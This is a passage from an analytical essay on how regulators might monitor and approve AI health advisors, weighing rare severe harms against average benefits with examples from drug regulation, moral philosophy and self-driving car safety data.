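Linked health records would let monitors look for hospital admissions among users without waiting for reports. Some ChatGPT users already link their records, though they may differ from users who don't. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to make Doctronic's pilot conditional on access to patients' existing records. This was meant to improve renewal decisions, but the same access could also show what happened to patients afterwards.

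Privacy rules can make harms harder to trace. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires individual data to be stripped of identifying details before outside auditors can use it for validation. This protects patients but makes it difficult for an auditor to find out whether one of them later went to hospital. A health system that runs an advisor and also treats its users has fewer such obstacles. Utah has signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

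Monitors also need to know who followed the advice. If the advice doubles the risk for those who follow it, but only a fifth of users do, the risk among all users rises by 20%, which the test in the example would usually miss. Prescriptions are easier to track because pharmacies record what they dispense, whereas a chatbot's logs show what it told someone but not whether they acted on it. The developer could ask users a week later, but those who were harmed most would be the least likely to answer.

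Logs are more useful once a failure is known. If one patient reports a dangerous answer about a drug combination, the developer can search for everyone else who received similar advice and warn them.

Model updates can make an increase in risk harder to detect. If a developer releases a new version every four weeks and the people monitoring it restart the count each time, they would expect only four cases per version in the example above, and would often miss a doubled risk before the next release. Combining the counts across versions doesn't solve this. If a safe version ran for 20 weeks and its replacement doubled the risk, the old version's good record would delay the alarm from about nine weeks to about 25.

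Monitors must at least know which version each patient used. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record this for every AI tool. By contrast, under a federal rule, certified health record systems no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform from December 28, 2026, Nonalgorithmic reports.

Developers can also retest each version before release. If they run 30,000 saved cases through both the old version and the new one, experts need to read only those where the advice differs in substance. If 2% differ, reading those 600 answers takes about 100 hours, instead of 5,000 hours for the full set. This works well for a product that picks from a short list of treatments, because a computer can compare the choices exactly. With free-text advice, software has to detect whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and it may miss that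 a warning has been left out. The comparison also doesn't reveal dangerous advice that both versions give.

After the retest, the developer can assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare what happens to them. Both groups should have the same underlying risk, so the developer doesn't have to guess an expected count. As in a non-inferiority trial, ruling out a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 harm takes about 210,000 users per version. A chatbot with a million health consultations a day could reach that number within a day if most came from different people, but the developer would then have to wait for the outcomes. Nolla's pilot would need hundreds of times as many patients as its first two stages include.

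## How much average benefit can justify a rare severe harm?

Suppose that in every 10,000 cases, an AI advisor prevents 20 moderate harms, such as a month of illness, and causes one severe harm, such as a death. Four rules for deciding whether to approve it have serious defenders, and they lead to different decisions here.

In this invented example, 10,000 people would suffer 100 moderate harms and no severe ones without the advisor. With it, the same people would suffer 80 moderate harms and one severe one.

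### Maximize expected net benefit

Under this rule, the approver converts all harms to a common unit and approves the advisor if it prevents more than it causes. If one severe harm is as bad as w moderate ones, then per 10,000 cases

net benefit = 20 − w × (number of severe harms)

With one severe harm, the result is positive if w is below 20.

The case for this rule is that it counts everyone's interests and, over many decisions, leaves people better off in total than any other rule. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people would also choose it if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Such a person would weigh a 1-in-500 chance of escaping a moderate harm against a 1-in-10,000 chance of suffering a severe one.

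But the approver rarely knows the severe-harm rate. If a test of 10,000 cases found no severe harm, the upper bound on that rate is 3 per 10,000. For the advisor to be worthwhile even at that rate, w must be below 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7. If the test had found one severe harm, the bound would be 4.7 per 10,000, and the limit on w would fall to a little more than 4.

Choosing w is even harder. NOHARM weights a severe error three times as heavily as a moderate one, and the advisor passes easily at that weight, but the weights were meant only to give a stable ranking of models. Health economists often count lost years of healthy life instead. If a moderate harm takes away a fifth of someone's health for a month, that person loses a sixtieth of a healthy year. Someone who dies at 50 might lose 30 years, which is 1,800 times as much, and the advisor fails badly at that weight.

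### Cap the severe harm

An approver can instead set a maximum rate of severe harm and choose the most beneficial advisor that stays below it. If the maximum is 2 per 10,000, the advisor's true rate of 1 per 10,000 is low enough, but a test with an upper bound of 3 per 10,000 can't show that. A test with 100,000 cases would have about a 79% chance of showing it.

A cap stops a developer from offsetting extra deaths with extra convenience, and outsiders can check whether a product meets it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defends a broader version of this idea. It defines acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimizing total risk. The constraints can include a limit on total risk as well as limits on particular kinds of harm.

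A cap ignores how much benefit an advisor provides. An advisor that causes 1.9 severe harms and prevents a single moderate one would qualify, while one that causes 2.1 and prevents 1,000 would not. Setting a cap also still requires a judgment about how bad a severe harm is. Someone who would accept at most 2 severe harms in return for preventing 20 moderate ones is treating each severe harm as 10 times as bad as a moderate one.

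### Give extra weight to the worst outcomes

Many people would pay more to avoid a small chance of disaster than its expected cost. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this can be perfectly rational. In Buchak's theory, people may differ in how much the worst possibilities count, even if they agree on how likely and how bad each one is. For this example, the theory gives

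weighted harm = g(chance of any harm) + (w − 1) × g(chance of severe harm)

The function g sets how much weight a probability q gets. If g(q) = q, the formula gives the ordinary expected harm, and the advisor passes if w is below 20.

Buchak often illustrates risk aversion with a function that amounts to g(q) = 1 − (1 − q)². For rare harms, this nearly doubles the weight of moderate and severe ones alike, so the break-even value of w only falls to 19.8. A steeper function has a much larger effect. If g(q) is the square root of q, then

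without the advisor: √0.01 = 0.1

with the advisor: √0.0081 + (w − 1) × √0.0001 = 0.09 + 0.01 × (w − 1)

The advisor now passes only if w is below 2. General caution therefore hardly affects the decision, which changes only if the approver gives a 1-in-10,000 chance far more than a hundredth of the weight of a 1-in-100 chance. Tail averages are just as sensitive, with a break-even value of 20 over the worst 1% of cases and 1 over the worst 0.1%.

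In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This rule seems to fit an approver choosing for millions of strangers. But caution favors refusal in this example only because no severe harms occur without the advisor. If the advisor also prevented some strokes, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes could favor approval.

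An expected-value approver could also reply that the totals are predictable and the uncertainty is mostly about who will be harmed. Over a million cases, the advisor would almost certainly prevent about 2,000 moderate harms and cause about 100 severe ones.

### Approve only where the benefit is clear

The fourth rule limits approval to the groups or uses where benefit clearly exceeds harm, as the FDA did with alosetron. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases are about managing a long-term medicine and the other 8,000 are about new symptoms.

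| Use | Moderate harms prevented | Severe harms caused | Break-even value of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term medicines | 15 | 0.1 | 150 |
| New symptoms | 5 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 20 |

If a severe harm is 10 times as bad as a moderate one, approving the advisor for both uses gives a net benefit of 10. Approving it only for questions about medicines gives 14, because this avoids nine-tenths of the severe harm and keeps three-quarters of the benefit. Limiting approval in this way can also justify approving a product that would otherwise be rejected. If a severe harm is 30 times as bad, the advisor does more harm than good when approved for both uses, but is still well worth approving for medicines.

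The drawback is that each use needs its own evidence. Suppose a test of 10,000 cases found no severe harm, but only 2,000 of those cases were about medicines. Up to 3 severe harms per 2,000 medicine cases could still occur. The break-even value at that upper bound is 15 ÷ 3, or 5, lower than the 6.7 for both uses together. The developer also has to stop people from using the product for anything else, which is difficult with a chatbot.

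The next table applies the four rules to the whole example, with a severe harm counting as 10 moderate ones.

| Rule | If the severe-harm rate is 1 per 10,000 | If the approver relies on a clean test of 10,000 cases | What the decision depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected net benefit | Approve | Refuse | How bad a severe harm is |
| Cap of 2 per 10,000 | Approve | Refuse until there are more tests | The upper bound on the rate |
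| Extra weight for the worst outcomes (square root) | Refuse | Refuse | How much very small chances count |
| Only where benefit is clear | Approve for medicines | Refuse until there are more tests | Whether the approver can separate the uses |

Across all four rules, the largest disagreement is about values. More testing might lower the estimated harm rate by a factor of three, from 3 per 10,000 to 1 per 10,000, but the two ways of setting w differ by a factor of 600. A more precise estimate of the harm rate will therefore be of little help to an approver who hasn't decided how much weight to give a severe harm.

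### Refusal has victims too

An approver who always assumes the upper bound guards against only one of two possible mistakes. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, the economist Manski (2022) judges decision rules by maximum regret, the most a choice could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight.

Suppose the severe-harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3 per 10,000, and w is 10. At a rate of 3, approving would be worse than refusing by 3 × 10 − 20, or 10 moderate harms. At a rate of 0, refusing would be worse than approving by 20. Refusal has the larger maximum regret, so this approach favors approval, as it would for any w below 13.3.

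Drug regulators face a similar trade-off. Approving a drug that doesn't work exposes patients to side effects for nothing, and rejecting one that works leaves them with their disease. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates how high that chance should be to minimize the total expected harm from both mistakes.

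They assumed that a drug either works or has only side effects, with equal probability. The best cutoff for the trial result is then

cutoff = d ÷ 2 − ln(R) ÷ d

Here d is the result expected from a working drug, in standard errors, and R is how many times worse it is for a patient if the regulator rejects a working drug than if it approves a useless one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the cutoff is halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and a working one. For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and d is 2.83 in the best trial, so the cutoff is about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96.

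To estimate R, they divided the severity of each disease by the average severity of harm from medical treatment, which they put at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death).

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
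| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

By this calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar figures of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

This is a good argument against using one standard of proof for every disease, but the percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and more than half of ineffective drugs would pass. A single average for the harm of treatment also fails to distinguish rare severe harm from common mild harm. A drug that gives everyone a headache and one that kills a few people could both score 0.07.

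For an AI advisor, the equivalent of the disease's severity is how badly people would fare without the advice. NOHARM's no-action baseline suggests that refusal could seriously harm people who have no doctor. It does much less harm to people who can see one tomorrow.

### When an approval is hard to reverse

The usual reply is that a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong approval. An approver can reconsider a refusal when there is more evidence, but withdrawing a product takes time, and its users and maker may resist. In the United States, a drug stays approved unless the company asks to end the approval or the FDA starts a withdrawal process, according to the consultancy Prometrika. In the European Union, the company must renew an approval after five years, and a conditional approval needs a new assessment every year.

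An example shows how much this matters. Suppose an advisor handles 10,000 cases a year, and a severe harm counts as 10 moderate ones. The advisor is equally likely to cause 0.5 severe harms a year, for a net benefit of 15, or 3, for a net loss of 10. One more year of testing would show which. Over five years, the expected results are:

- **Approve now, with no withdrawal:** half of 5 × 15, minus half of 5 × 10, or 12.5.
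- **Test for a year, then approve only the good version:** half of 4 × 15, or 30.
- **Approve now, and withdraw the bad version after a year:** half of 5 × 15, minus half of 1 × 10, or 32.5.

If the approver can't withdraw the product, waiting is much better, even though approving it today has a positive expected value. If withdrawal takes only a year, approving now is slightly better. Software is quick to switch off, which favors early approval, but approving now and withdrawing later works only if monitoring reveals the harm within a year.

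### Who is harmed

The 20-to-1 comparison doesn't account for who benefits and who suffers. The person the advisor kills might have been safe without it, for example because they would have seen a doctor. Many people think this matters morally, even if the total harm falls.

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. Foot argued that making the gas would be wrong, but that a doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose instead of one who needs all of it. In both cases, five people would live and one would die. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

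This view supports being stricter about harm that an advisor causes than about harm it fails to prevent, but it is harder to apply to an advisor than to a gas. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who was about to call an ambulance, its answer fails to warn them, yet they would have been safer without it. It's also unclear whether a regulator injures people by approving an advisor or by refusing to, because refusal stops people from getting advice they want, which is more than failing to help them.

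Another difference is that the patient in Foot's example gets nothing from the gas, whereas a user who is severely harmed by the advisor had the same chance of benefiting as everyone else. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that we should judge a policy by whether it is justifiable to each person given their prospects beforehand. On this view, a vaccine that saves many children and kills a few can be acceptable if it improves every child's chances of survival.

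Other philosophers look at what actually happens to each person. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. He argues that we must rescue the worker at once, even if that interrupts the match for any number of viewers, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. If we judged the advisor this way, one death would outweigh any number of moderate harms. The same standard would rule out most medicines, so it is hard to accept as a general rule for approval, but it explains why giving millions of people clearer wording does not seem to justify a death.

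Frick's test is more practical, but it requires the approver to know who bears the risk. Suppose all the severe harm in the example falls on the 1% of users who are pregnant. Their risk of severe harm is 1 in 100, while their chance of benefit is still 1 in 500. The advisor would be worth using for them only if a severe harm were less than a fifth as bad as a moderate one, which is absurd. The average over all users would still justify approving the advisor, even though no informed pregnant woman should use it.

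### Does consent settle it?

There is a case for letting users choose an advisor if they know its risks. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. He thought an officer may pull the person back if the bridge is certain to fall and there is no time for a warning. If the bridge is only dangerous, the officer should warn the person and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too agitated to think clearly.

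A chatbot's users are mostly in the second situation, since the danger is real but small. But a notice that the product "can make mistakes" is a poor warning, because users can't tell from it whether the chance of a fatal mistake is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Often the developer doesn't know either. Mill's exceptions also cover some users at greatest risk, including teenagers and people in a suicidal crisis.

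Consent is weaker when people have no good alternative. Someone who can't afford a doctor has little choice about using a free chatbot. That is a reason to make the chatbot safer, but taking it away wouldn't give them a doctor. Users also can't consent to risks on behalf of other people, such as a baby whose parent asks about a fever.

### The argument over self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise the same question, and the evidence on them is much better. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a common standard called positive risk balance, which requires a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver, with safety usually measured by deaths.

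*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes the case for releasing cars that only just meet this standard. RAND researchers Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars until 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures.

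The first cars would save very few of those lives. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so cars that are 10% safer and cover 1% of all miles would save about 37 people a year. The argument therefore depends on early release helping later cars become safer or more common sooner. The model assumes it does, because self-driving software learns from experience on the road. Kalra warned that one crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, and thought the best time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving car company. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.

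Koopman and Widen object to judging cars by total deaths alone. They imagine cars that halve all road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, 15 of them on foot, 50 would die now, 30 of them on foot. The cars would benefit the people riding in them while killing more people who never chose to ride in one. Koopman and Widen also argue that a car that rolls through stop signs would be unacceptable even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions.

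Crash totals also miss some of the harm. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in the way. Nobody has definitively shown that any of them injured someone, but delaying a fire engine is dangerous. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the difficulty of finding a fair human baseline first in its list of problems.

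The crash evidence now strongly favors the cars of the leading company, Alphabet's Waymo. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with average drivers in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, or about 3 of these serious crashes where average drivers would have had 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so they have not shifted injuries onto pedestrians as in Koopman and Widen's example.

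Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles, excluding minor scrapes that a human driver wouldn't report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The rate was 4% higher in Austin, though from a small sample. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

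The choice of which drivers to compare the AI with also matters here. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a report by Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but says the finding is wrong. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. The US rate is a little under 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, hardly lower than the national rate. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* criticizes the industry for claiming success before it has enough evidence on deaths, and warns that a software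 update could undo a safety gain. In a reply to a reader, Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and predicts that the public will judge robotaxis one incident at a time.

I think the large fall in serious injuries makes a rise in deaths unlikely, since most things that prevent serious crashes also prevent fatal ones.

Waymo's record also weakens one part of RAND's argument. Its cars reached this level of safety while covering less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, so at least one developer could improve without a mass release of cars that were "slightly better than human."

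### One error repeated across millions of users

Waymo's cars also show how one fault can affect every copy of a product. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because the cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to investigate whether the update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said all the affected cars had the fix. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026), schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six, but Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

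A single software update can make a whole fleet of self-driving cars start passing stopped school buses, while human drivers make this mistake separately. Similarly, even if an AI advisor and a large group of doctors have the same average error rate, an update can make the advisor start giving the same bad advice to many patients, while the doctors are unlikely to all start making the same error at once.

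Suppose doctors handle a million cases a day and severely harm 1 patient in 10,000. If their mistakes are independent, they harm about 100 people a day, and the number rarely falls outside 80 to 120. Now suppose one AI model handles all the cases. Of every 100 versions, 99 harm nobody and one has a fault that severely harms 1 patient in 100. The average rate across versions is still 1 in 10,000, but the faulty version harms 10,000 people a day while it is in use.

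Harms that happen at the same time are worse than the average suggests. If 10,000 extra people need intensive care on the same day, some will die for lack of a bed. Each harm is then more serious than it would have been alone, so even an approver who only maximizes expected benefit should give it more weight. Koopman and Widen include such correlated losses in their definition of risk, and give the example of robotaxis that stopped together when a concert overloaded the phone network.

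A good record is also less informative for an AI model than for doctors. A million cases handled by thousands of doctors are enough to estimate their average error rate quite precisely, but a million handled by one version of a model provide little evidence about the next version. In the example, there is a 61% chance that the first 50 versions are all harmless, and an approver who saw only those would have no sign of the danger.

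Second opinions also protect patients less when both come from the same model. Two doctors whose mistakes are independent will rarely both miss a diagnosis, but a patient who asks the same model twice may get the same wrong answer both times. The same can happen when the patient's doctor consults that model.

One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of doctors takes years. But the school-bus recall shows that regulators may still doubt that a fix worked even after it has reached every car.

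Releasing each new version in stages limits the damage. Spreading users across models from different companies should also help, but less than it might seem, because different models often make the same mistakes, as they did in Wind and colleagues' radiology study.
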